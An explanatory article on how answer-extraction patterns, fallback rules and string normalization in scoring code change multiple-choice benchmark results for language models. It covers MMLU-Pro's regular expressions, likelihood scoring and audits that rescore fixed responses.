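# How answer extraction and fallback rules affect multiple-choice benchmark scores

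## From a written response to a mark

The published score on a multiple-choice benchmark is usually the share of questions on which a language model picked the correct option. The model responds in text, which may be a single letter or several paragraphs of reasoning, and a scoring program has to find the chosen option in that text before marking it. Programs differ in how they search and in what they record when they find no answer, so two programs can give the same response different marks.

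*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) gives an example from factory inspection. An evaluator asks a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, whether an industrial part is defective. The options are "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". The model replies, "The object is a nail," which a human reader would say doesn't answer the question. MMAD, a benchmark for finding defects in industrial products, marks the reply correct. Its scoring program picks the option that most resembles the reply by character overlap, however weak the resemblance, and here that option is "Yes". A program that records "no answer" when it finds no option marks the same reply wrong. A program that ignores the reply and checks which option the model assigned the higher probability could give either mark.

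Every multiple-choice item has a question, a number of options (k of them) and an answer key, which is the option the benchmark counts as correct. In MMLU, the benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, built from 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, k is four, so blind guessing scores about 25%. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write the accuracy over N items as

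Acc = (1/N) Σ 1[ĉᵢ = aᵢ]

where aᵢ is the answer key for item i, ĉᵢ is the option that the scoring program recorded, and the bracket counts 1 when the two are equal and 0 otherwise. What the model meant appears nowhere in the formula. It affects the score only through ĉᵢ.

### Scoring without reading any text

When MMLU came out, Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-3 on it without searching any text for an answer. They ended every prompt with "Answer: " and looked at the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the next token, which is the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. They took whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" had the highest probability as the model's prediction. This method, called likelihood scoring, always yields an option, so scorers never have to interpret a reply like the one about the nail.

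The method also works when the options are phrases instead of letters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who maintain a widely used open-source scoring toolkit, the LM Evaluation Harness, set out the calculation. For a prompt x and an option y made of m tokens, the program adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it:

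log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The scorer adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each of the k options and picks the option with the highest total. Every term is negative or zero, so long options tend to lose. For example, if one option is a single token with a log probability of −2.0 and another has four tokens at −0.8 each, the totals are −2.0 and −3.2, and the short option wins. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −2.0 and −0.8, so the long option wins. Evaluators can also divide by the number of bytes, or subtract the option's log probability without the question. These corrections can lead to different choices from the same probabilities.

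So likelihood scoring also involves choices, and they can have large effects on scores. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, compares three MMLU scoring programs on the same set of models. LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 when the program compared the probabilities of the four letters and 0.488 when it compared the probabilities of the full option texts. Falcon-40B scored 0.558 and 0.527, so the two models swapped places. The prompts also differed by a few words, which may explain some of the gap. The third program had the model write out a letter and checked the text. It gave LLaMA-65B 0.637, almost the same score as comparing letter probabilities.

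That agreement depends on the model writing a letter. Hugging Face gives the example of a biology question on which the most probable next token is "Zygote", though the correct letter is the most probable of the four letters. Likelihood scoring awards the point, but a program that reads the generated text does not. Either mark is defensible. The model did rank the right option first, but only after likelihood scoring had ruled out every other token, and the post suggests that this help may favour weaker models too much.

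Researchers still use likelihood scoring for base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) uses the LM Evaluation Harness to compute the log-likelihood of every option on its multiple-choice tasks.

### Why parsing became necessary

Evaluators moved to written answers partly because many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text and no probabilities. Biderman and colleagues point out that this restriction pushes outside evaluators towards generated answers, which adds variation from prompt format and answer extraction. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, switched because of this restriction when they scored MMLU with HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework. Their prompts included five solved examples, each answered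 with a letter. Most models followed the pattern, but Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added an instruction to give only a single letter.

An instruction to answer with only a letter works when the letter is all the evaluator wants. It is much less attractive when step-by-step reasoning would improve accuracy, because it stops the model from writing that reasoning out. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 22.4% to 33.5% on AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, but lowered it from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA.

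Likelihood scoring doesn't fit such responses because it uses the probabilities at a fixed position, directly after "Answer:". A model that reasons first may reach its conclusion three hundred tokens later, at a position that can't be known in advance, and the probabilities at the start are computed before it has worked through the problem. Kojima and colleagues sent the reasoning back to the model in a second call, followed by the words "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", but they still had to search the new output for the first capital letter.

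Reasoning still raises scores on newer models. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five open models on MMLU with and without reasoning, and reasoning added between 3.7 points (Qwen3-32B) and 11.8 points (a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters). The comparison slightly favors reasoning, because the scores without it come from likelihood scoring, while each score with it comes from whichever of several extraction methods worked best for that model. The paper's examples also show why answers are hard to extract. A single model may put its answer in a LaTeX box on one question and on another write out the text of the option, such as "fornix", instead of the "(D)" that the scoring program looks for.

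### The parts of a scoring rule

Hasan and Lwowski define a scoring rule as a function s that takes a response r and returns either one of the k options or "no answer":

s(r) → {1, …, k} ∪ {⊥}

The symbol ⊥ stands for "no answer". For generated text, the function has two parts, a parser and a fallback. The parser looks for the model's chosen option in the response. If it finds none, that is a parse failure, and the fallback determines what the program records. The parse-failure rate, f, is the share of responses that are parse failures, so 50 parse failures in 1,000 responses give f = 0.05. Hasan and Lwowski call this rate non-compliance.

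Fallbacks come in a few forms. A random fallback picks one of the k options at random and scores it as if the model had chosen it. A nearest-option match assigns the response to the option it most resembles, as in the nail example. Some programs record the same option every time. Others record a null value, the ⊥ in the definition, which earns no credit but is distinct from a wrong choice, so anyone with the records can count the parse failures.

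Most parsers consist of regular expressions. A regular expression is a text pattern that a program can search for, with some characters standing for themselves and others for a range of possibilities. *ABCD* (2026), a study of biases in multiple-choice tests, quotes one from the official scoring code of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options:

`answer is \(?([A-J])\)?`

The words "answer is" and the space after them must appear exactly as written. `\(?` matches an optional opening bracket, `([A-J])` matches one capital letter from A to J and keeps it as the result, and `\)?` matches an optional closing bracket. The pattern returns C for "The answer is (C)." but nothing for "So it must be C.", although any reader can see the answer. It also returns C for "The answer is Calcium", even if calcium is option B, because it takes the first letter of the word.

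The last two cases show the two errors a scoring rule can make. If the answer key is C, a program that records "So it must be C." as a parse failure and marks it wrong under-credits the model, which gave the correct answer. With the same key, a program that records C when the model answered calcium, option B, over-credits it by marking a wrong answer correct.

Scoring programs usually try several patterns in order. *ABCD* uses four, starting with a version of the MMLU-Pro pattern and ending with much looser ones, and keeps the last match of each. If the model produces no answer, the program chooses an option at random. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning on medical images, first searches for "Answer: X", where X is a letter from A to D. It also publishes the share of each model's responses that parsed successfully, because a low share confounds comparisons of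 accuracy.

### An audit with the responses held fixed

Comparing published scores is a poor way to measure the effect of a scoring rule, because the prompts, model versions and settings usually differ as well. Hasan and Lwowski instead generated the responses once, using greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token rather than sampling at random. They then scored the same stored text under different rules, so any difference between a model's scores comes from the scoring rule.

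Their audit covers eight peer-reviewed benchmarks that pair questions with images. Besides MMAD, these are MMMU (university-level questions in many disciplines), ScienceQA (school science), OmniMedVQA and PMC-VQA (medical images), POPE (yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture), and MathVista and MathVision (mathematics with figures). For each benchmark, Hasan and Lwowski ran the scoring function from a fixed version of the official code on the responses. To check their setup on MMAD, they compared its marks with those from the benchmark's complete scoring program. The marks were nearly identical for four of the five models and differed by 0.2 percentage points for the fifth.

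The five open vision-language models are Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Pixtral-12B. On MMAD, changing only the fallback moved the scores of Pixtral and Llama by as much as 22 percentage points. The other three models' scores didn't change, because those models reply with clean letters. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government evaluation bodies, gives the common advice to apply the same scoring criteria to every model. MMAD's nearest-option match follows that advice on these five models, yet it raises the scores of only two of them.

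The same document recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Hasan and Lwowski also needed human judgements, because a gap between two rules' scores doesn't show which rule is closer to what the model said. They drew 130 MMAD responses from Pixtral and Llama: 110 parse failures and, for comparison, 20 clean answers. Readers saw the question, the options and the response, but not the answer key or any program's mark. They labelled each response with the option the model gave as its answer, with "none", or with "multiple" if it contradicted itself. One reader was an author of the paper and the other did not know its hypothesis. They agreed on 38 of the 40 responses that both labelled. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then labelled all 130 under the same conditions and matched the human label on 127. A smaller check on PMC-VQA covered 60 responses.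 The human evidence is therefore strongest for yes-or-no questions, where a model's answer is easiest to identify.

The audit covers a narrow range of models, which limits how far its numbers apply. Hasan and Lwowski tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in 4-bit form, which stores each weight in four bits so that the model fits on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. They chose this range because hospitals and factories that cannot send data to an outside company are likely to run such models. They tested no proprietary or much larger models. A model that reliably answers with a letter that the extraction rule can read would show no fallback effect.

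The fallback's effect is also easier to isolate in some benchmarks than in others. ScienceQA's parser accepts only one wording, which the five models rarely used, so Hasan and Lwowski treat that result as a finding about the code and leave it out of their headline figures. PMC-VQA runs text matching on every response, including those already parsed correctly, so they had to separate the effect of the fallback from the effect of overwriting correctly parsed answers. The MMMU figures come from one seeded run of a random fallback, and another seed would give somewhat different figures.

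## Writing the rules that find the answer

A parser that uses a cascade tries its patterns in order, from specific to loose, and stops at the first match. The specific patterns match responses that use the wording the prompt asked for. The loose ones match some of the other responses, but they can also pick up a letter that the model did not give as its answer.

### MMLU-Pro's three patterns

MMLU-Pro's prompt tells the model to think step by step and then finish with "the answer is (X)", where X is the letter of the correct option. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, describe two patterns for finding that letter, followed by a random choice among the options if both fail. The released code has a third pattern between the second one and the random choice, and *ABCD* quotes all three:

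1. `answer is \(?([A-J])\)?`
2. `.*[aA]nswer:\s*([A-J])`
3. `\b[A-J]\b(?!.*\b[A-J]\b)`

The first pattern finds C in "The answer is (C)." The second finds a letter after "answer:" or "Answer:". Its `.*` matches any run of characters, and its `\s*` matches any amount of white space, including line breaks, so the letter can be on the next line. Unlike the first pattern, the second does not allow a bracket before the letter.

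The third pattern does not require an announcement. The symbol `\b` marks a word boundary, the point where a letter or digit meets a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the text, so `\b[A-J]\b` matches a capital letter from A to J that stands alone. The part in parentheses is a negative lookahead, which cancels the match if another standalone letter comes later. The pattern therefore finds the last standalone letter.

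The responses below are invented, for a question with ten options.

| Response | Pattern that matches | Recorded option |
|---|---|---|
| The two terms add up to 14, so the answer is (C). | first | C |
| Answer: C | second | C |
| Answer: (C) | third | C |
| It has to be C. | third | C |
| It has to be C, not D. | third | D |
| C fits best, as far as I can tell. | third | I |
| The drug is heparin. A higher dose would be unsafe. | third | A |
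| None of the options fits. | none | a random option |

In the third and fourth rows, the loose pattern works as intended, finding the C that the model plainly chose and the stricter patterns missed. In the next three rows, it returns a letter that the model didn't choose. The pronoun "I" is a capital letter standing alone, and so is the article "A" at the start of a sentence. An apostrophe also counts as a word boundary, so "I'm" and "I'd" match too. Wang and colleagues gave 83% of the questions ten options, so "I" is usually a real option and the program can't rule it out.

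A letter found this way is effectively a guess. If the answer keys are spread evenly over ten options, a stray "I" will match the key about one time in ten, as often as a random choice would. But a random choice happens only after a parse failure, so an evaluator who logs parse failures can count it, while a stray "I" is recorded as a successful parse and lowers the parse-failure rate.

How often a parser gets that far depends on the model. *ABCD* counted which step resolved each response for 13 open models on MMLU-Pro, using patterns adapted to find an option's full text instead of its letter. For most models, the first step resolved more than 95% of responses. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, it resolved 73%, and 25% went to the last two steps, mostly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. MMLU-Pro's own three patterns would all fail on "The answer isC." because the first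 requires a space before the letter, the second requires a colon, and the third requires a word boundary before the letter.

Copying a pattern correctly also means copying its flags, the settings that a program passes along with it. In Python, the dot in `.*` matches any character except a line break unless the program sets a flag called DOTALL. Take this two-line response:

> Option B ignores friction.
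> F includes it, and that settles the matter.

With DOTALL set, the third pattern's lookahead finds the F on the second line, so the pattern returns F. Without it, the lookahead stops at the end of the first line without finding another letter, so the pattern returns B. In general, the pattern returns the last standalone letter in the response when the flag is set. Otherwise, it returns the last standalone letter on the first line that contains one. In a long response, that line may be the model's opening remark about an option it later rejects. *ABCD* prints the pattern without flags, as papers generally do, so anyone rebuilding the parser has to take them from the function call in the released code.

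The DOTALL flag also changes what the second pattern matches. Its opening `.*` matches as much text as it can, so with DOTALL the pattern finds the last "Answer:" in the response that has a letter after it. Without the flag, `.*` stops at a line break, so the pattern finds the last such "Answer:" on the first line that contains one.

### Strict and permissive patterns

An extraction pattern also has to match the answer format that the prompt requests. EvalScope's *mmlu pro*, a documentation page from another evaluation toolkit, describes the same benchmark with a different format, "ANSWER: [LETTER]". MMLU-Pro's first two patterns would miss the reply "ANSWER: C" because they are case-sensitive. If an evaluator combined EvalScope's prompt with MMLU-Pro's parser, every response that followed the instructions would fall through to the loosest pattern.

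Worked examples in the prompt also help, since they show the model the format as well as the task. EvalScope includes five by default. A British government version of the test, documented in UK Government BEIS's *MMLU-Pro*, includes none by default. Two MMLU-Pro scores can therefore come from models that had very different amounts of help with the format.

The simplest approach is to use one strict pattern with no fallback. *eval_multi_choice*, a 16-line scorer on the machine-learning platform Weights & Biases, searches for "Final Answer:" followed by a letter from A to F and raises an error if it finds none. The advantage of an error is that it is hard to overlook. But the pattern ignores case and doesn't require the letter to stand alone, so it extracts D from "Final Answer: definitely C" because "definitely" starts with that letter.

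Requiring a word boundary on both sides of the letter prevents that. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial visualization, adds the boundaries so that words like "All" and "Backward" aren't read as options A and B. Boundaries don't help with the article "A". "Answer: A cube with one corner missing" still gives A, whichever option describes the cube. *DiversityMedQA* (2024), which looks for demographic bias in medical diagnosis, deals with the pronoun "I" by leaving it out of the letters its pattern accepts. Its questions only have options A to D, so limiting the pattern to those four letters would have excluded "I" along with every other impossible letter. Neither change excludes the article "A", and MMLU-Pro has to accept both "A" and "I" as answers.

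At the permissive end, each extra step recovers fewer answers and introduces new mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses six steps for multiple-choice responses. The parser looks first for a letter in a LaTeX box, then for the phrase "the answer is (X)", a letter at the end of the response, a letter with some context, the last token from A to D, and finally a digit from 1 to 4, which it converts into a letter. It reports that it found no answer only if all six steps fail. The digit step makes sense for a model that has numbered the options, but a chemistry response that names no letter and ends "So there are 3 isomers" would be recorded as option C.

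*Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses a restricted fallback rule on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. Its parser first looks for the word "answer". If that fails, it looks for letters next to weaker signs, such as the asterisks that make text bold. Models use bold for many kinds of emphasis, so the parser accepts a letter found this way only if it is the only match. This rule prevents some false extractions but misses some correct ones. For example, the parser extracts D from a response where only D is bold, but extracts nothing from a response that bolds B while considering it and D at the end, although most readers would say the answer is D.

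A strict parser tends to under-credit because it misses "It has to be C" and any other wording that its programmers didn't foresee. A permissive parser catches more of these answers but also credits some responses that contain no answer. If the program records parse failures as null values, an evaluator can find the strict parser's mistakes by reading those responses, while the permissive parser's mistakes are mixed in with thousands of correct parses. That's a good reason to stop a cascade before its last, most permissive step, provided the evaluator does read the failures.

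ScienceQA's released extraction pattern requires the exact wording "The answer is X.", with no brackets. Hasan and Lwowski found that the models they tested tended to write "The answer is (X)." instead. Llama-3.2-11B had the highest failure rate, with 84% of its responses failing to parse. Of those 507 failures, 460 contained the bracketed form. None had been cut off by the length limit, and the median length was 110 characters. Any reader would have accepted the bracketed answers, but the program chose options at random in their place.

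Accepting both spellings raised Llama's score from 0.448 to 0.743 on the same stored responses and moved it from last place to fourth among the five models. This gain understates the damage, because the 0.448 includes 30.3 points from random picks, whereas the 0.743 was calculated with unreadable responses counted as wrong. Without random picks, the original pattern would have scored about 0.145. With random picks in both, the scores would be 0.448 and about 0.80. The fix is a small change that makes the brackets optional, as two pieces of MMLU-Pro's first pattern already do.

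### Six rules on five reasoning models

Jo and colleagues measured the effect of the rules on models that reason at length before answering. They used three sizes of Qwen3 (32, 14 and 8 billion parameters) and two smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1: R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B. They ran the tests in the LM Evaluation Harness, capped each response at 4,096 tokens and marked a response wrong whenever a rule found no answer. They compared five rules:

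- **strict-match**, adapted from the harness, takes whatever follows "The answer is", "The answer:" or "The final answer:".
- **flexible-extract**, also from the harness, takes the last letter in brackets, such as "(C)".
- **instructed-format** adds a request to the prompt for an answer in the form `"answer": "C"` and then searches for that form.
- **answer-is-correct** extends strict-match with variants such as "X is the answer" and "X could be the correct answer".
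- **last-extract** takes the last capital letter that stands alone.

All the rules keep the last match, in case the model corrects itself. Unlike the others, the instructed-format rule requires a change to the prompt, which may change what the model writes, so comparing it with the other rules tests more than the parser.

On MMLU-Pro they added a sixth, the rule built into the harness for that benchmark. The scores are percentages.

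| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict-match | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| flexible-extract | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 38.0 | 41.3 |
| instructed-format | 52.6 | 59.5 | 45.8 | 38.7 | 49.7 |
| last-extract | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 42.2 | 45.3 |
| answer-is-correct | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 37.6 | 53.5 |
| built-in rule | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 | 43.3 | 58.3 |

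Qwen3-32B scores 15.3 under strict-match and 72.1 under the built-in rule, a gain of 56.8 points. Strict-match gave no credit for 84.7% of the responses, and guessing at random among ten options on all of those would have added only about 8.5 points. Lucky guesses may therefore explain a little of the gain, but most of it has to be correct answers that strict-match failed to find.

Two features of the strict-match pattern, as Jo and colleagues print it, may explain why it lost so many answers. It begins with a capital T, so it misses "So the answer is (C)." It also ends with a dot that its writers probably meant as a full stop. In a regular expression, a plain dot matches any character, and a literal full stop needs a backslash before it. The pattern therefore drops the last character on the line, whatever it is. From "The answer is C." it drops the full stop and keeps C, but from "The answer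 is C" it drops the C and keeps nothing.

The extraction rule also changes the models' ranking. Under the built-in rule, the Qwen3 models rank in order of size. Under strict-match, the smallest narrowly comes first, and under instructed-format, Qwen3-14B leads Qwen3-32B by 6.9 points. Qwen3-8B beats R1-Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, by 16.7 points under last-extract and by 6.3 under the built-in rule, but loses to it by 3.9 under instructed-format, so results from the same experiment could support choosing either model.

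Larger models in a family usually do better, so Jo and colleagues treat that ordering as a sign that a rule is working. It is reasonable to take an unexpected ordering as a warning, but the expected one is weak evidence for any particular rule, because a parser can produce it and still misread many answers.

Part of the shortfall in the flexible-extract row may come from the range of letters the pattern accepts rather than its insistence on brackets. Apart from strict-match, which accepts any text, the patterns in the paper's appendix accept only the letters A to D. That range covers the original MMLU, but most MMLU-Pro questions have options up to J. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, a pattern limited to A to D could score at most a little over 40%. Scores above 60 under answer-is-correct and last-extract suggest that those two accepted more letters in this run.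 The three Qwen3 models' scores under flexible-extract, all within 0.1 of each other at about 47, look more like a ceiling. A parser's pattern has to accept every option letter in the benchmark, which is easy to check.

Two groups can use the same extraction rules and still get different scores. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports MMLU-Pro scores of 79.8 for Qwen3-32B and 73.9 for R1-Qwen3-8B. When Jo and colleagues applied the firm's extraction rules in their own setup, they got 63.0 and 40.7. They suspect that the firm's prompts were better suited to the task. Their own cap on response length may also have lowered their scores, if it cut models off before they answered.

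The maintainers of MMLU-Pro, by contrast, offer several ways of extracting answers and describe their effect on the results as minor in the introduction to their code repository, TIGER-AI-Lab's *MMLU-Pro*. They give no figures there, but the claim is plausible for the models they had in mind. Wang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt for every model except two versions of Gemini, and each example ended in the wording that the first pattern matches. Models that copy the examples will get much the same score from any sensible parser. The models in the table above reasoned at length and finished in no fixed format, and parsers differ on such output. Both findings can therefore be right, but the maintainers' claim can't be assumed to hold for a new model or a new prompt until someone has checked.

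The five rules handled one response from Qwen3-32B differently. Strict-match matched nothing. Answer-is-correct took a letter from the middle of the reasoning because its pattern didn't allow for the LaTeX commands around the model's actual conclusion. Instructed-format returned the text of the option without its letter. Flexible-extract got the right answer. Last-extract returned C, a unit of measurement at the end of the option's text.

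### Which match to keep, and where to search

A long response often contains several letters that fit a pattern, and the program has to keep one. Suppose a model writes, "The answer is B. Wait, I misread the units. The answer is D." The first match is B, but the model clearly settled on D, the last match. This is why *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) keeps the last match on a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, as *ABCD* does on the original MMLU-Pro.

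context-bench's *multiple choice*, the documentation for a small evaluation library, describes a series of extraction rules, tried in order, for MMLU-Pro and several other benchmarks. The final rule takes the first standalone letter, whereas MMLU-Pro's own final rule takes the last. On "Option B ignores friction, so it must be F", context-bench's final rule returns B and MMLU-Pro's returns F.

The last match can be wrong too, as "It has to be C, not D" showed. Part of the problem is that "first or last" covers two decisions, which announcement of an answer to use and which letter to take after it. The right choice is usually the first letter after the last announcement. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) uses this approach. Its parser takes the last three non-empty lines, splits them at phrases such as "answer is" or "final answer:", keeps the final piece and returns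 the first match in it. Given "At first B looked right, but the answer is C, not D", it would search only " C, not D" and return C.

Before the same parser looks for a letter, it checks for phrases such as "we cannot determine". If it finds one, it records "No answer!" and stops. This works when the model gives no answer, but it also makes the parser miss the B in "We cannot determine the exact mass, but the answer is B."

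Keeping the first matching letter rather than the last can change scores a lot on MMAD, the factory-inspection benchmark. Its repository contains 13 scoring scripts for different models or setups, all with the same answer parser, but Hasan and Lwowski found that 11 of them keep the last matching letter and two keep the first. The choice makes almost no difference for the five models in their main audit, because only Pixtral wrote two option letters in one response, and it did so in 19 of the 8,350 responses.

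They then ran a reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on the same 1,670 questions. It had no parse failures, so the fallback was never used. But the model tends to repeat the list of options in its reasoning before it answers, and a parser that keeps the first match will often pick a letter from that list. Scripts that keep the last match recovered the model's stated answer in all 1,666 cases where there was one to compare. Scripts that keep the first match extracted a different answer in 15.9%. The score was 0.784 with the last match and 0.689 with the first, a difference of 9.5 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 13.1).

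Each question has two options, so every disagreement turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The two percentages therefore imply that keeping the first match removed deserved credit on roughly 12.7% of the questions and gave undeserved credit on about 3.2%. Comparing scores alone shows only the net loss, and a parse-failure rate of zero doesn't reveal either error.

Many of these mistakes disappear if the parser searches only the part of the response where the answer should be. Reasoning models usually mark where their reasoning ends, so the parser can discard everything before that marker. This would remove the repeated list of options on MMAD and the letter that answer-is-correct found in the middle of Qwen3-32B's reasoning. If a model reaches its output limit before writing the marker, the parser has nothing left to search, so it needs to handle cut-off responses separately.

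A narrower search can also miss the model's answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models that take audio as input, asks for an answer tag and reads from the last such tag to the next line break, so it extracts an empty string if the model puts its choice on the line after the tag. Similarly, the multilingual pattern in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.evals.answer_parsing* (2025) allows spaces and tabs between the answer phrase and the letter, but no line break. MMLU-Pro's second pattern does allow a line break, but if "Answer:" is followed on the next line by "Because the current is constant", it takes the B in "Because" as the answer.

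Benchmark developers sometimes change which part of a response the parser searches without announcing it. The parser for MMMU, a university-level benchmark of questions with images, reads the entire response. The parser for its successor, MMMU-Pro, reads only what comes after the last "Answer:". Hasan and Lwowski found this change in the code but not in either benchmark's paper. It's probably an improvement for models that reason before answering, but a reader comparing scores on the two benchmarks would naturally attribute the whole difference to harder questions.

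The text being searched can also include parts of the prompt, because reasoning models often repeat their instructions. The instructed-format prompt gives `"answer": "C"` as its example. If a model quotes that line and never gives an answer in the same form, the rule will return C. MMLU-Pro's prompt avoids this problem by using "(X)", which a pattern limited to the options A to J won't match.

Questions that ask for the incorrect option cause a different problem. Jo and colleagues point out that many patterns search for words like "correct", while the model's answer to these questions is the option that is not correct. Suppose the question asks which of four animals is not a mammal, and the model writes: "Bats are mammals, so **A** is correct. Whales are too, so **B** is correct. The gecko is a reptile, which leaves **C**." A pattern that looks for a letter followed by "is correct" extracts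 A if it keeps the first match and B if it keeps the last. It can't extract C, the model's answer, because it doesn't match the final sentence.

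## Comparing the extracted answer with the answer key

When the parser returns a letter and the answer key is also a letter, the program only has to compare the two. Marking is harder when the extracted answer is text, such as "C. arid and parched", and the key is "C". Some programs use exact match, which compares the two as strings. Others work out which option the text refers to, then compare that option with the key.

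The choice between exact match and option extraction affects the records as well as the score. Option extraction records which option it found in each reply, or that it found none. Exact match records only a 1 or a 0, so a reply that names the wrong option gets the same 0 as a reply that names none, and readers can't calculate the parse-failure rate from those scores.

### Exact match and normalization

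*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, defines exact match as strict equality between the model's output and a correct reference, and makes it the default for MMLU. For some other tests, including the law-school admission test LSAT, the default is quasi-exact match, which compares the two strings after putting them in lower case and removing punctuation, extra white space and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) gives an example where the reply and the reference differ only by the article in "the Antarctic", so the exact match score is 0 and the quasi-exact match score is 1.

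This kind of normalization suits short written answers, and evaluators used it on them long before they applied it to chatbots. *SQuAD* (2016), a set of reading-comprehension questions, ignored articles and punctuation in its exact-match metric. Even so, human answers matched other people's answers to the same questions only 77.0% of the time. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Multiple-choice questions avoid some of this trouble because the model can copy the correct wording, but the program still has to identify which part of the reply to compare.

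Suppose the question is what "xeric" means, and the correct option is C, "arid and parched". The model outputs "C. arid and parched". Exact match compares the whole output with the key, "C", and marks it wrong. Quasi-exact match also marks it wrong, because it reduces the output to "c arid and parched" and the key to "c", which still differ. Label extraction finds the standalone C and marks the output correct. Option-text matching searches the output for the wording of each option, matches "arid and parched" to C, and also marks it correct.

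The table gives the marks for that reply and four others.

| Reply | Exact match | Quasi-exact match | Label extraction | Option-text matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | correct | correct | C, correct | no answer |
| (C) | wrong | correct | C, correct | no answer |
| C. arid and parched | wrong | wrong | C, correct | C, correct |
| arid and parched | wrong | wrong | no answer | C, correct |
| B. arid and parched | wrong | wrong | B, wrong | C, correct |

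A person would read the first four replies as the same answer, but no column marks all four correct. A program that tries label extraction and then option-text matching would mark all four correct. The marks for exact match also depend on how the benchmark stores its key. If the key is the text "arid and parched" instead of the letter, the fourth reply is the only one that either form of exact match accepts. Someone trying to reproduce an "exact match" score therefore also needs to know how the key is stored.

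According to lm-evaluation-harness' *scoring and metrics*, the toolkit automatically scores multiple-choice tasks by accuracy but has no default metric for tasks with generated text. Evaluators who move a benchmark from likelihood scoring to written answers therefore have to choose a metric themselves, such as `exact_match`.

Normalization causes errors of its own, because programmers wrote the rules for phrases rather than option labels. The code in Hugging Face's *exact match* converts text to lower case, then deletes punctuation, then deletes articles, and finally tidies the spaces. It converts the label "A" to "a" and then deletes it as an article, which leaves the key as an empty string. A reply of "A" still matches because it also becomes empty, but so does a blank reply, a row of dots or the word "The". If a quarter of the keys are "A", a model that returns nothing would score about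 25%.

The same code turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis", so a model that leaves out the type is still marked correct. It also deletes decimal points and minus signs, so "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" become the same string. If both are options, the wrong one can be marked correct. Hugging Face's simpler metric compares strings unchanged by default, but it has optional cleaning settings, one of which deletes every digit. With that setting on, "3 mg" matches "30 mg".

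An empty string is especially confusing when a blank also has a meaning. *SAGE-QA* (2026) scores a reading test in which some questions have no answer and the model should decline them. Its program checks the raw reply for a refusal and stores the result separately, so an answer that normalization erases isn't counted as a refusal. A multiple-choice scorer can take the same precaution with its null value.

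Some evaluators loosen the comparison further. *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023) lists a quasi-prefix exact match, which accepts an output that begins with the reference after both are normalized. With "C" as the key, this would accept "C. arid and parched", but if applied literally it would also accept "Cool and damp", because that begins with the same letter. If normalization removes articles, the key "A" becomes an empty string, and the rule would accept every output. The rule makes sense for references several words long but is risky for single-letter labels.

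### Matching the wording of the options

Programs that map text to an option usually look for both the option's label and its text, but they differ in which they try first. *Beyond Accuracy* checks whether the extracted answer equals an option's text, then whether it contains any option's text, and only then looks for a letter. *Don't Blink* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, looks for a letter first. It takes the last option letter in the final 300 characters, or in the whole response if there is none there, and checks the option texts only when it finds no letter.

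If a model answers "B. arid and parched" when "arid and parched" is option C, a program that checks the wording first records C, while one that checks the letter first records B. Neither is obviously right, because the model may have copied the wrong letter or the wrong text, and a careful reader might refuse to choose. A scorer could record such conflicts separately so that an evaluator can see how many there are.

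Searching for an option letter first is a poor choice when the options have short, distinctive texts. *Don't Blink* also uses this letter-first procedure for a yes-or-no benchmark, with "Yes" as option A and "No" as option B. If the search accepts any standalone capital letter, the reply "No. A shadow makes the line look longer" is extracted as A, or "Yes".

Searching the reply for an option's text goes wrong when one option contains another. Suppose option A is "hypertension", option C is "pulmonary hypertension", and the model answers "This is pulmonary hypertension", which contains both. The program in *Beyond Accuracy* returns the first option that appears, which is A. *Don't Blink* keeps the option that appears latest, which is also A if the program measures position from the start of the option's text. Checking the longest options first avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with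 a reply like "The scan rules out pulmonary hypertension", where the model rejects the option it names.

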